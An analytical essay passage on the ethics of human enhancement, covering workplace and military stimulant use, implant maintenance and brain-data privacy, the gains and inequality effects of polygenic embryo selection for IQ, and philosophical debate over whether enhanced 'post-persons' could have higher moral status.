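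Gains on laboratory tests may not carry over to real work. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (2025), 75 people studied for an exam one day and sat it the next. Some took methylphenidate before studying, some before the exam, and some took only placebos. The three groups got similar grades.

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, found that the drugs could lower the quality of people's work on hard problems. Forty adults tried to pick the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack with a weight limit, a task that resembles many everyday planning problems and has no quick method that always works. In each of four sessions, they took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo. On methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each puzzle and moved about six more items in and out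 of the knapsack, but were no more likely to find the best answer. All three drugs reduced the average value that each move added, apparently because people searched less systematically. People who were above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs.

A manager who judged these people by their time at the desk would have rated them higher when they were taking methylphenidate. Workplace pressure to take a drug can therefore build even if the drug improves only the appearance of effort.

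Stimulants help tired people much more than rested people. *Fatigue in Aviation* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which pilots stayed awake for 37 hours and took 100 milligrams of modafinil after 17, 22 and 27 hours. Their flying accuracy stayed within 15 to 30 per cent of its normal level. But the drug doesn't replace sleep. According to a 2026 review, *Sleep deprivation*, repeated doses may not stop performance from declining and may make people overconfident.

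Employers, then, could mainly get longer hours and more alert night shifts from these drugs. The insurance office example is realistic in that respect, although a gain of 25 per cent is generous. A law limiting working hours would remove much of the reason to take the drugs.

### How many workers take them

*Pharmacological Neuroenhancement in the Field of Economics* (Dietz, Soyka and Franke, 2016) noted that there was plenty of data on the use of neuroenhancing drugs by students but very little on their use by people with jobs. The best series comes from German health-insurance surveys, summarised in *Pharmacological Neuroenhancement*, which found that 5 per cent of employees had taken such drugs at least once by 2009 and almost 7 per cent by 2015. Half of the users in 2009 wanted to improve their mood and 43 per cent wanted to reduce anxiety, so many seem to have been trying to cope with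 work rather than outdo their colleagues. In *The relevance of pharmacological neuroenhancement for stress and resilience* (Darwig, Gaum and colleagues, 2022), 152 company doctors estimated that 10.9 per cent of workers used the drugs, though doctors see an unusual sample of the workforce.

Workers have reasons to hide this kind of drug use. *Use of illicit and prescription drugs for cognitive or mood enhancement* reports a survey of surgeons in which 8.9 per cent admitted on an anonymous questionnaire to having used drugs to improve their thinking. The figure was 19.9 per cent with randomised response, a method in which chance decides which question each person answers. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but researchers can estimate the total from the known probabilities. The odds of having used drugs were about a third higher for each step up in the pressure surgeons felt to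 perform at work. The survey can't show that the pressure caused the drug use, because ambitious surgeons might both feel more pressure and be more willing to take drugs.

These figures are all well below the 45 per cent at which the insurance office reaches its tipping point. But use could be far higher in particular firms or hospital departments, and a worker's targets depend on the people in the same department.

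### Stimulants and consent in the armed forces

Many American military pilots have taken stimulants on duty with their commanders' approval. The Congressional Research Service (2021) reported that every service's policy described this as voluntary, and that Air Force commands allowed stimulant prescriptions only for pilots of fighters, bombers and some reconnaissance aircraft. A general named Leaf pointed out in *Stimulant is pilots' last tool* (2003) that the consent form for "go pills", as pilots call dextroamphetamine, states in six places that taking them is voluntary.

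Press reports at the time quoted another part of the form, which allowed a commander to find a pilot unfit to fly the mission if the pilot refused the pills when they seemed necessary. The rule may be sensible, since an exhausted pilot is dangerous, but it means that refusing could hurt a pilot whose career depends on flying missions. The U.S. Air Force's *Program keeps pilots awake, alert* likewise describes taking the pills on a long mission as advisable but up to the pilot, who decides after consulting a flight surgeon and a commander, whose advice is hard to treat as optional.

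A pilot who refuses stimulants may also be almost alone. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues cite surveys in which 65 per cent of pilots deployed in the 1991 Gulf War had used dextroamphetamine, and so had 97 per cent of those flying sorties of under 17 hours in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In a later study of landings on an American aircraft carrier, pilots had taken modafinil on a third of the flights, and junior pilots took it more often than senior ones. Their lower rank could explain this, or they may have found the flying more tiring.

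Pilots can fly missions without the pills. Military.com's article *Navy* (2003) reported that Navy pilots had used them only three times in two years and relied on coffee and cola instead. Air Force missions were often longer, which may partly explain the difference between the services, but commanders' attitudes probably mattered too. The same article describes how two Air Force pilots mistakenly bombed Canadian soldiers near Kandahar in 2002, killing four and wounding eight. Some people blamed the pills for clouding the pilots' judgement. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues found no proven case of serious harm from dextroamphetamine among pilots on operations.

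The UK Ministry of Defence study, which does not represent official policy, doubts that soldiers can give properly voluntary consent, because they are trained to put orders ahead of their own interests. It leaves open whether a soldier who refused augmentation would be disobeying a lawful command, and whether augmenting soldiers against their will would be assault. It adds that a commander who ordered someone to take a stimulant known to impair judgement might be liable for the harm that followed.

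Armed forces already order soldiers to accept some medical treatments, and the US military discharged more than 8,000 people for refusing a covid-19 vaccine. A vaccine protects the soldier who receives it and everyone in the same barracks, while a stimulant mostly lets a commander ask more of a tired person. An order to accept a treatment is therefore easier to defend when the treatment protects soldiers from a threat they would face anyway, such as a new nerve agent, than when it makes them more useful.

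Countries can also put pressure on one another. The ministry's study says national interest may decide the matter in the end, because a country that refuses to augment its forces could lose influence and security to one that does. UK Strategic Command's *MOD's universal soldier* (2021) warns that falling behind in augmentation could be even more dangerous than falling behind in cyber warfare. This puts governments in the same position as the 55 claims handlers who didn't want the drug. Their fear may be premature, though. Wavell Room's *Military Human Augmentation* (2025) judged military augmentation still some way off and found the evidence for exoskeletons, powered frames that support a soldier's body, unconvincing.

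### Whether surgeons or pilots could have a duty to take a drug

On 22 May 2010, an Air India Express flight crashed on landing at Mangalore, killing 158 people. The captain had slept for the first hour and 40 minutes of the flight, which lasted just over two hours, and grogginess probably impaired his judgement. Investigators attributed 23 per cent of major aviation accidents between 2001 and 2012 to fatigue. If a safe pill could prevent some of these deaths, perhaps pilots ought to take it.

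The argument for such a duty has three steps:

1. People who accept responsibility for others' lives must take reasonable precautions against harming them.
2. A precaution is reasonable if it greatly reduces a serious risk and costs the person little.
3. For a tired surgeon or pilot, taking a stimulant is such a precaution.

Few people would reject the first step, since surgeons already have to wash their hands and stay sober. The third step is much weaker. In 2012, Colin Sugden and colleagues tested modafinil on sleep-deprived doctors. The drug helped them plan and think flexibly, but they did no better on a surgical simulator. Overconfidence is also a particular danger in an operating theatre, because a surgeon who feels alert may not hand over to a colleague.

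Even a drug that worked well would have to be better than the alternatives. A tired surgeon has a duty to stop if the hospital can postpone the operation or call in a rested colleague. Making her take a pill would shift the burden of understaffing from the hospital to her body. Airlines can cancel a flight, carry an extra pilot or let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and civil aviation does not endorse stimulants. Military pilots sometimes have ground troops depending on them and nobody to take over. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues accept stimulants in that situation only as a last resort.

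The strongest case for a duty to take an enhancing drug is an emergency in which nobody can take over. A surgeon who has been treating earthquake victims for 20 hours, with no relief until morning, might well be wrong to refuse a single dose that she knew she tolerated. That wouldn't by itself entitle her hospital to require her to take it, or to plan its rota on the assumption that she would. People can have a moral duty that nobody may force them to carry out, especially when it concerns what they put into their own bodies.

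A legal duty could still develop through competition. "Must the Surgeon Take the Pill?", a 2014 article by the legal scholars Imogen Goold and Hannah Maslen, examines this possibility under English negligence law. In England, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did. As long as most surgeons avoid stimulants, a surgeon who refuses them is safe. If nearly all surgeons came to take them on night shifts, a patient's lawyer could argue that a surgeon who had not was negligent. The patient would also have to prove that the pill would probably have prevented the mistake, which would be difficult for a drug with such modest effects.

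### Implants that someone else maintains

A worker who dislikes a stimulant can stop taking it, but an implant requires surgery to put in and often to take out, and it depends on batteries, software and technicians while it is in place.

Brain implants are still experimental treatments for serious illness. On 25 November 2026, Elon Musk's company Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the large trial a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the volunteers will have ALS, a disease that gradually causes paralysis, and that just over 30 people have received the company's implant so far. No employer can yet ask staff to have an implant, but patients have already experienced depending on a manufacturer.

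Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed below the shoulders and learned to move a cursor by thought. About a month after his surgery in January 2024, about 85 per cent of the implant's threads came loose from his brain. Observer's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Gets FDA Green Light to Implant Brain Chips* (2024) reports that he cried at the thought of losing what he had gained. Engineers restored much of the function by changing the software. Only Neuralink could have done this, and it had a strong reason to help because its first patient was attracting worldwide attention.

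Second Sight, a Californian company, had less reason to keep helping its patients. Its Argus II implant gave more than 350 blind people a crude form of vision by sending images from a camera in a pair of glasses to electrodes on the retina. The company stopped making the device in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt in 2020. A 2022 investigation by IEEE Spectrum found that patients could no longer get repairs or replacement parts. One of them, Barbara Campbell, had been changing trains on the New York subway when her implant beeped and shut down for good. Patients had to choose between risky surgery to remove a failed device and leaving it in, where it could complicate a brain scan.

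Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, lost an implant that still worked. In 2010 she joined a trial by the American company NeuroVista, whose device recorded her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely. She could then take medication or get somewhere safe, and she came to feel that the device was part of her. When NeuroVista ran out of money, she and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy the implant, but surgeons removed it. She had agreed to a temporary trial before she knew what living with the device would be like. The ethicist Frederic Gilbert, who interviewed her, treats the removal as the loss of a part of herself.

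An implant supplied by an employer would add another risk, because a worker who resigned could lose the use of it. Suppose a bank paid for an implant that let a trader read several screens at once. If she left, the bank could end the software licence, and she might have to pay for removal herself or go without updates that protect her from hackers. A rival bank might hire her only if it used the same system. She would therefore have less power to refuse unpaid overtime than before the operation.

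The UK Ministry of Defence study describes the same problem for soldiers. Some might need surgery to remove or downgrade military implants before returning to civilian life, and living without the implants could harm their mental health. The study leaves open whether the state or the veteran should pay for upkeep after service. It also notes that people with pacemakers often have no right to the data their devices transmit, and that a person's implant could legally belong to someone else.

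A right to keep the device would have helped Leggett but done little for Campbell, who kept hers. Patients and workers also need money set aside for repairs, perhaps through an insurance fund that makers or employers must pay into before the first operation. The law could require a maker that closes down to give its designs and software to another firm. These rules would make implants more expensive, but without them the person with the implant bears the whole cost when a company fails.

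### Who may read a worker's brain

Employers can collect brain data without an implant. Verdict, a technology news site, reports that companies have put brain sensors into hard hats, caps and earbuds to track fatigue and attention. A lorry driver may welcome an alarm that sounds before she falls asleep, but she may not want her manager to be able to look up how often her attention drifted last month.

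In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global standard on neurotechnology, meaning devices that interact with the nervous system. A guide by its Canadian, German and British national commissions sets out what UNESCO recommends for employment:

- Employers should consult workers and their representatives, and decide jointly with them, before introducing neurotechnology. Its purpose should be to promote workers' health, well-being, privacy and safety (paragraph 124).
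- Use should be strictly voluntary. Each worker must actively opt in after receiving full information, and can opt out at any time (paragraph 124).
- Governments should prohibit employers from using brain data for purposes the workers have not agreed to, or from collecting it outside work (paragraphs 125 and 128).
- Employers should not share the data outside the business without the worker's explicit approval and a legal basis (paragraph 125).

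The recommendation's paragraphs on employment also cover other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements and heart rate. But the recommendation is non-binding (UN News, 2025), so a worker could rely on it in court only after her country had put it into law.

Some binding rules exist, including a 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution that protects brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled against Emotiv, an American maker of headsets that record brain waves, in a case brought by the former senator Guido Girardi. According to a summary on the site Mindomo, the court found that the company had violated his rights by keeping his brain data for research without explicit consent, even in anonymised form. Girardi was a customer and could have stopped wearing the headset. An employee whose manager gives her one is in a weaker position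 to refuse, and it is not yet settled how much her consent would count under the amendment.

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not count fatigue as an emotion, so it would probably ban a headband that shows managers when an employee is frustrated but not one that detects when a driver is sleepy. The Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation, has drafted guidelines that apply its data-protection convention to brain data. The convention allows organisations to collect only the data they need for a stated purpose. A company that bought headbands to prevent accidents could not use the readings to decide whom to promote.

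OnLabor's *Neuro-surveillance and the right to be humans at work* argues that such limits are too weak and that employers should not be able to read workers' minds at all. A ban would protect workers who are afraid to say no, but if it also covered fatigue alarms, it could lead to deaths. One compromise would be to let the alarm warn the driver but send nothing to her employer.

An opt-in rule would stop a manager from ordering staff to wear an attention-monitoring headband, but competition between workers could still pressure them to wear one. If half the drivers shared their attention scores to win the best routes, the company might assume that the others had something to hide. UNESCO's requirement of joint decisions could help, because workers could agree that nobody's scores would affect routes, pay or dismissal. But a majority could vote for monitoring that a minority hates, so individual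 workers would still need the right to refuse.

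## Inequality between enhanced and unenhanced people

Even if the law stopped employers from demanding drugs and implants, enhanced people would still affect everyone who competes with them or buys what they produce. They could take places that are fixed in number, such as seats at medical school, but they could also make other people richer by producing more. Whether other people gain or lose overall depends partly on how soon everyone can afford the technique. A further problem with embryo selection is that the children it produces will pass part of their advantage on to their own children.

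### A hundred applicants for ten posts

Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and the employer hires the ten with the highest scores on a test. Scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and a $500 pill adds 5 points. If only the applicant in 15th place takes it, she rises to about ninth and gets the job that would have gone to the applicant in tenth place.

If all 100 take the pill, every score rises by 5 points and the order stays the same, so the same ten people get the posts and the applicants have spent a total of $50,000 for nothing. A high rank is a positional good, meaning something whose value to its holder depends on others having less of it. Height is partly positional, since nobody would stand out if everyone grew five centimetres taller, whereas a healthy heart is worth just as much when other people have one too.

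Now suppose the pill also improves people's work. Each of the ten people hired produces $12,000 more a year, and each of the other 90 produces $2,000 more in a job elsewhere. Output rises by $300,000 a year, which is six times the cost of the pills even if everyone has to buy them again every year. The 90 may still have a complaint if their employers keep the extra $2,000, because each of them is then $500 worse off and other people get the whole gain.

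If only the richer half of the applicants can afford the pill, they can expect six or seven of the ten posts instead of five. Output still rises, but some of the poorer applicants lose posts to people who were no more able than them before taking it. Giving the poorer half the pill too would restore the original ranking and raise output further.

### Forecasts of a genetic aristocracy

In the 1997 book *Remaking Eden*, the biologist Lee Silver imagined the United States in 2350. About a tenth of the population, the "GenRich", whose ancestors bought improved genes over many generations, control the economy and the media. Everyone else is a "Natural" and does low-paid work. The two classes eventually become separate species. The legal scholar Maxwell Mehlman called such a ruling class the "genobility" and feared that democracy would not survive it.

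For these forecasts to come true, the enhancement has to be large, stay out of most people's reach for generations and remain within families that rarely marry outsiders. The philosopher Allen Buchanan disputes the second condition in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). He regards literacy, computers and vaccines as earlier enhancements that began with a few people and then spread. Many became more useful as they spread, since reading is more useful when other people can write. Buchanan expects governments to subsidise enhancements that make people more productive, for the same reasons they pay for schools. He does not think enhancements would spread automatically, and with two colleagues he proposed an international institution that would reward inventors for getting valuable inventions to the poor.

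His argument fits pills better than embryo selection. Modafinil and methylphenidate are out of patent, and any factory with a licence can make them. Reading DNA has also become much cheaper, but a woman still has to take hormones and have her eggs removed in a clinic to produce several embryos. And while adults who never went to school can still learn to read, a child whose parents could not afford embryo selection can't have it later.

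### How much embryo selection adds

Companies rank embryos by a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants. The expected gain from implanting the embryo with the highest score, compared with one chosen at random, is

gain = E(n) × r × σ

E(n) is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of n random draws from a bell curve falls, on average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The accuracy, r, is the correlation between score and IQ among siblings, and σ is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the whole population, and siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, so σ is 15 × √(1 − 0.5), or about 10.6 points.

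With five embryos and an accuracy of 0.3, the gain is 1.16 × 0.3 × 10.6, or about 3.7 points. Ten embryos would give 4.9 points and a hundred would give 8, so going from five embryos to a hundred would only roughly double the gain. At this accuracy, the higher-scoring of two embryos would become the more intelligent child only about 60 per cent of the time.

The scores' accuracy has to be measured by comparing siblings, because the scores also reflect differences between families. For example, some variants are more common among people who grow up in richer homes, and so predict test results without causing them. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence* attributes about half of the scores' predictive power to differences between families. That half doesn't help parents choose among their own embryos, since all the embryos would grow up in the same family.

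### Estimates since 2014

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. In their simulation of 10 million couples, described in *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), selecting the best of ten embryos gained 11.5 IQ points. This matches the formula's result for a perfect predictor and a genetic spread of 7.5 points, so it estimates what selection might eventually achieve.

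Real scores were much weaker. In *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 points with the technology of the time, which implies an accuracy of about 0.2 for five embryos. They also tested height scores in large families and found that the top-scoring child was usually not the tallest.

Two other calculations estimate the most that embryo selection using common genetic variants could raise IQ. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* assumes that a score based on these variants could explain at most 14 per cent of the differences in IQ between siblings. Selecting from ten embryos would then gain about 6 points, less than the 8 points by which one person's results typically differ between two tests a month apart. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*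 uses a higher estimate of how much common variants matter and arrives at a ceiling of 9 points.

| Estimate | Predictor | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | Perfect | 11.5 points |
| Gwern | Best score available in 2016 | about 3 points |
| Gwern | Best possible from common variants | 9 points |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | Best possible from common variants | about 6 points |
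| Nucleus Genomics | Its own score, 2026 | about 7 points |

All these figures apply only if the chosen embryo becomes a baby, but some embryos do not survive freezing and others fail to implant. When Gwern modelled these losses with data from two groups of patients, the gain from the 2016 score fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points.

### What companies sell and who has checked it

In 2025 the American startup Nucleus Genomics began offering predictions of embryos' IQ. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* recounts that in July a competitor, Herasight, announced a predictor that it said was worth 6 to 9 extra IQ points and accused Nucleus of making unreliable predictions.

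Nucleus released a new model for scoring embryos in September 2026 and advertised a difference of 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who did not use the score would usually implant one in between, so the gain from using it is about 7 points with ten embryos, or about 5 with five.

Nucleus's arithmetic is sound. The company says that its score accounts for 19 per cent of the variance in ability between siblings. That means an accuracy of 0.44, for which the formula gives a gain of 5.4 points with five embryos and 7.1 with ten. The 19 per cent is above the 14 per cent ceiling because Nucleus adjusted it for the unreliability of the short test that the siblings took. If people's results on two sittings of that test correlate at about 0.6, the company's score explains only 11 or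 12 per cent of the variance in the results themselves. The adjustment is reasonable, since parents care more about a child's ability than about one test result, but it increases the claimed gain by more than a quarter.

A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately tell which embryo would be the smartest, and Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded that doctors should not yet use polygenic embryo screening at all. Nobody can yet compare the adult IQs of children chosen this way, because the oldest are about six. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the evidence comes from modelling.

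The price is high for a gain of this size. A woman interviewed for CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* paid Nucleus about $10,000 to screen her embryos, mainly because she wanted a healthy child. City News Service's *Super babies?* says a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection costs $50,000 to $200,000 and that the customers are mostly rich families in the technology industry.

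### Whether selection could create a ruling class

Suppose a tenth of parents use embryo selection, the same share as Silver's GenRich and about the most that Gwern thinks would ever accept IVF for it. If their children gain 5 IQ points and are otherwise average, 4.8 per cent of them would have an IQ above 130, compared with about 2.3 per cent of other people. They would then make up 19 per cent of everyone above 130. This is a serious advantage in a contest for a few places, though most people above 130 would still be unselected.

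The advantage grows as the required IQ rises. Selected children would be almost three times as likely as others to have an IQ above 145. According to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the screening company Genomic Prediction, has said that parents would be interested in a test that tripled a child's chance of getting into MIT. A 5-point gain would triple that chance only if MIT admitted students by IQ alone, with a cutoff of about 145.

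What happens in later generations depends on whom the selected children marry. Embryos' scores scatter around the average of their parents' scores, as *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping* found in IVF families. A selected woman with a 5-point genetic lead and an unselected husband would therefore have children with an average lead of 2.5 points. If they also used selection, the lead would be 7.5. If the family selected embryos in every generation but always married outsiders, its lead would follow

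next lead = (present lead ÷ 2) + 5

and would never exceed 10 points. But if selected people married only one another, each generation could add another 5 points, and by 2350 the lead could in principle pass 50. Silver's forecast therefore depends on marriage at least as much as on genetics. The sum also assumes that the same variants keep having the same effect, which is doubtful. In one British dataset, variants that went with higher IQ in the people who carried them went with lower IQ in the children of carriers who had not inherited them. Researchers do not know why.

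A class could also form around a genetic score that predicts very little. In the 1997 film *Gattaca*, employers reject people who were conceived without genetic screening, even though many of the predictions about them prove false. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* (Ogbunugafor and Edge, 2022) argues that the social effects of such predictions can be at least as powerful as the genetic differences. If schools and lenders treated a high score as proof of ability, children selected for high scores would get better teaching and cheaper loans whether or not they were more able. American law bars employers and health insurers from using genetic information, but the ban does not cover schools, lenders or life insurers.

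### Enhancements that go out of date

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks enhanced people would be at risk too, because a genetic enhancement happens once, before birth, while the technology keeps improving (Sparrow 2022). In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow 2015), he argues that this leads to an "enhanced rat race", in which each group of enhanced people risks losing jobs and other social goods to the next group. A woman given the best genes available in 2040 would, at 30, be competing with 25-year-olds who had better ones.

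*Yesterday's Child* (Sparrow, 2019) directs its argument at people who hope that gene editing will improve quickly, since the faster it improves, the sooner each version becomes obsolete. According to BioEdge (2026), Sparrow also fears that parents who paid for an enhancement because they thought it made a better child would have to regard that child as inferior to those born later. This does not follow, because parents can want the best education for a daughter without thinking less of her when schools improve.

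Several replies question whether progress would be fast enough. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* calls this premise speculation, though Sparrow never claims that rapid progress is likely. Embryo selection seems to be improving too slowly. The expected gain from selecting among five embryos rose about 3 IQ points in seven years, from 2.5 in 2019 to the 5.4 that Nucleus claims for 2026. Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, and older workers kept their jobs, partly because experience also matters.

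Better scores would also add little. Nucleus says its score captures 62 per cent of the common genetic variation in ability. A perfect score would raise the gain from selecting among five embryos to only about 6.9 points, and among ten to about 9, the same as Gwern's ceiling.

The rat race would become a real danger if parents could choose from hundreds of embryos or if laboratories could breed embryos in a dish. In iterated embryo selection, a method Shulman and Bostrom describe, technicians would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, combine these into new embryos and repeat. Ten generations might take five years instead of three centuries. Nobody has done this with human cells, and many parents might be put off because the children would be less closely related to them. But if the method worked, people born a few years apart could differ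 by far more than 3 points, and both Silver's forecast and Sparrow's would be much more plausible.

### Subsidies, taxes and bans

Many people expect enhancement to widen inequality. In a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, 73 per cent of American adults thought brain implants for healthy people would do so because only the wealthy would have them at first, and 70 per cent thought the same of editing babies' genes to prevent disease. These answers are evidence of public distrust, but they can't show whether inequality would widen. People who expect it to may still buy the technology, perhaps partly because they fear being left behind.

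A subsidy would deal with unequal access most directly. Embryo scoring is fairly cheap to provide for parents already having IVF. Gwern's 2016 estimate was $1,500 plus $200 per embryo, or $2,500 for five. But IVF itself costs at least $10,000, so providing both for the roughly 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year would cost about $45 billion, and every mother would need surgery. Additional schooling also raises IQ, by 1 to 5 points per year according to a 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, and unlike embryo scoring it can help children who have already been born.

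A free test would not help everyone equally either. Ogbunugafor and Edge report that the best genetic score for height explains 40 per cent of the variation among people of European ancestry but only 10 to 20 per cent among others. If scores for IQ lose accuracy to the same extent, families of other ancestries would get between half and 70 per cent of the gain that European families get. Governments could reduce this gap by paying for genetic studies of the groups researchers have neglected.

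Mehlman and Jeffrey Botkin proposed a lottery for access to genetic technologies. Access would then not depend on wealth, and a lottery would cost far less than a universal subsidy. The winners would come from every class, though they would still have an advantage over the losers.

A tax suits enhancements that are mostly positional, such as extra height, because each buyer leaves everyone else worse off. But a flat tax would deter poorer buyers most. An extra $10,000 would hardly matter to a couple spending $200,000, but it would double the price for the woman who paid Nucleus $10,000. The tax could restrict selection even further to the rich unless the government spent the revenue on people who went without.

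A ban would prevent the waste in the 100-applicant case, but also any rise in output. It would be hard to enforce against embryo scoring, because the same DNA data can predict both diabetes and IQ. In 2025 Nucleus accepted files from parents whose embryos another company had tested only for disease. Under a national ban, parents could send such a file abroad, and those with enough money could travel there for the whole treatment. Iterated embryo selection would be easier to prohibit, since it would need a specialised laboratory and months of work on each batch of embryos.

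The right policy therefore depends on the trait. Governments have good reason to subsidise screening for serious diseases once trials show that it works, because one child's better health doesn't make other children worse off, but they have no reason to subsidise selection for height. A gain of 4 or 5 IQ points is too small and uncertain to justify a universal subsidy or a ban, but sellers should have to prove that their predictions are accurate among siblings before they advertise that accuracy.

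## Whether enhanced people would have higher status or greater rights

A gain of five IQ points would not give anyone a stronger right to life. But repeated rounds of embryo selection, or edits to an upload, might one day produce people whose minds surpass those of ordinary adults by as much as ordinary minds surpass a chimpanzee's. Most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human. If the gap between human and chimpanzee minds justifies this, enhanced people might be justified in killing an ordinary person to save one of their own.

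An enhanced being with this higher moral status would be a post-person, also called a "supra-person". The objection to creating post-persons is that sacrificing ordinary people would become easier to justify. Even scrupulously moral post-persons could be entitled to do things to ordinary people that nobody may do to them now. Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, calls this the "inequality of immunity problem".

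### Whether anything could rank above a person

If persons were absolutely inviolable, meaning it were always wrong to sacrifice one to benefit others, no being could have stronger protection. McMahan (2009) argues in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* that few people believe persons are absolutely inviolable. Most would accept killing one innocent person if that were the only way to stop the murder of enough others.

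Suppose killing one ordinary person is permissible only if it saves at least 1,000 other ordinary people. McMahan then finds it plausible that someone could permissibly kill an ordinary person to save only 950 supra-persons, or 900. Killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000. Inviolability would then come in degrees, and ordinary people would have less of it than supra-persons. But he also supposes that supra-persons would live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being, so some of the difference could come from how much they would lose by dying.

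Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement would create a genetic aristocracy, and he also thinks there is no moral status higher than a person's. In *Still unconvinced, but still tentative*, Buchanan (2012) holds that moral status has a threshold, which a being reaches if it can be accountable for reasons, meaning that it can ask for a justification, give one and change its conduct in response. Others must therefore reason with such a being instead of manipulating it, and may hold it responsible for what it does. He can't see how having more of this capacity could make as much difference as having it at all. Neiders (2015), in *Can There Be Post-Persons*, compares the threshold to a driving licence, which gives an excellent driver no more rights than a mediocre one.

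This explains why existing differences between people don't affect their status. A judge who weighs arguments superbly has no stronger right to life than a witness who weighs them badly. On Buchanan's view, someone who reasoned far better than the judge would be more admirable but would have the same status.

The philosopher David DeGrazia replies with a story set in 2145. Genetic modification has produced "post-persons", who typically learn ten or more languages, are impartial whenever morality requires it and regard weakness of will as a psychological disorder. They see ordinary people as haphazard moral agents. DeGrazia thinks they would have about as much reason to rank themselves above ordinary people as ordinary people have to rank themselves above animals. He says a trained dog is slightly accountable, since its owner can expect it not to bite friends of the family. If the large gap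 between dog and owner puts a threshold between them, an equally large gap could put a second threshold between the owner and a post-person.

Buchanan denies that even the cleverest dog is accountable for reasons. A dog may learn not to bite, but it can't consider whether the rule against biting is justified. He adds that DeGrazia faces a dilemma. If every increase in accountability raises status, the judge has higher status than the witness. If only a large increase does, DeGrazia needs to explain where the second threshold lies, but he has no explanation.

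Demanding an exact threshold for accountability is too strict, because nobody can say exactly when a child becomes accountable. In his reply to his critics, *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), DeGrazia objects that making accountability the only criterion looks arbitrary. Other philosophers have proposed awareness of oneself over time, agency or symbolic thought as criteria, and many animals have some of these to some degree.

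DeGrazia argues that anyone who accepts a threshold in moral status between animals and persons should accept a second one between persons and post-persons, but he is inclined to give up both. He tentatively prefers the interests model, on which all beings that can feel have the same moral status. Under this model, people should still usually save a human before a dog, because the human has more to lose. Terrill argues that anyone who ranks persons above animals is committed to ranking post-persons above persons. But Terrill defines post-persons as having higher status, so the argument can't show that any enhanced person would be one.

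McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about people who merely have more of the capacities that humans already have. But self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons seem to have emerged when simpler animal capacities improved together, so further improvement might produce something new. He imagines, for example, a being that could feel another's mental states directly while reflecting on them from its own point of view. A doctor with this ability might treat patients better, but it is hard to see why it would be worse to kill her than to kill anyone else. McMahan concedes that this speculation proves nothing, but he finds it suspiciously convenient that the only important threshold lies just below human beings.

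### Agar's argument against creating post-persons

Agar argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that post-persons are probably possible and that it would be wrong to risk creating them. He distinguishes two kinds of threshold. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in ability raises status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements don't raise it, but a large enough improvement might. A language school uses weak thresholds. Two intermediate students can differ a good deal in their Spanish, but a much better student belongs in the advanced class.

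The differences between existing people could all count as moderate, so their equality fits a weak threshold as well as the strong one that Buchanan needs. Neiders points out that this doesn't settle which kind of threshold is real. If a being either can or can't be accountable, improving one that can won't turn it into another kind of being.

Agar argues by induction that higher moral statuses exist. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some, and persons have more. The abilities involved in practical reasoning seem to have no upper limit, so it would be surprising if the last change in status came at the human level. He suggests that nobody can describe the next status because understanding the abilities behind it would require having them. People could still defer to sincere and much better reasoners, as weak students of mathematics defer to strong ones.

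He admits that three cases are few to generalise from, and they may not form a series at all. A sheep differs from a rock because it can suffer, and people differ from sheep because they can answer for what they do. These two steps don't indicate that there is a third. Deferring to better reasoners would help only if they were also known to be sincere, and enhanced people would have an obvious interest in concluding that they mattered more.

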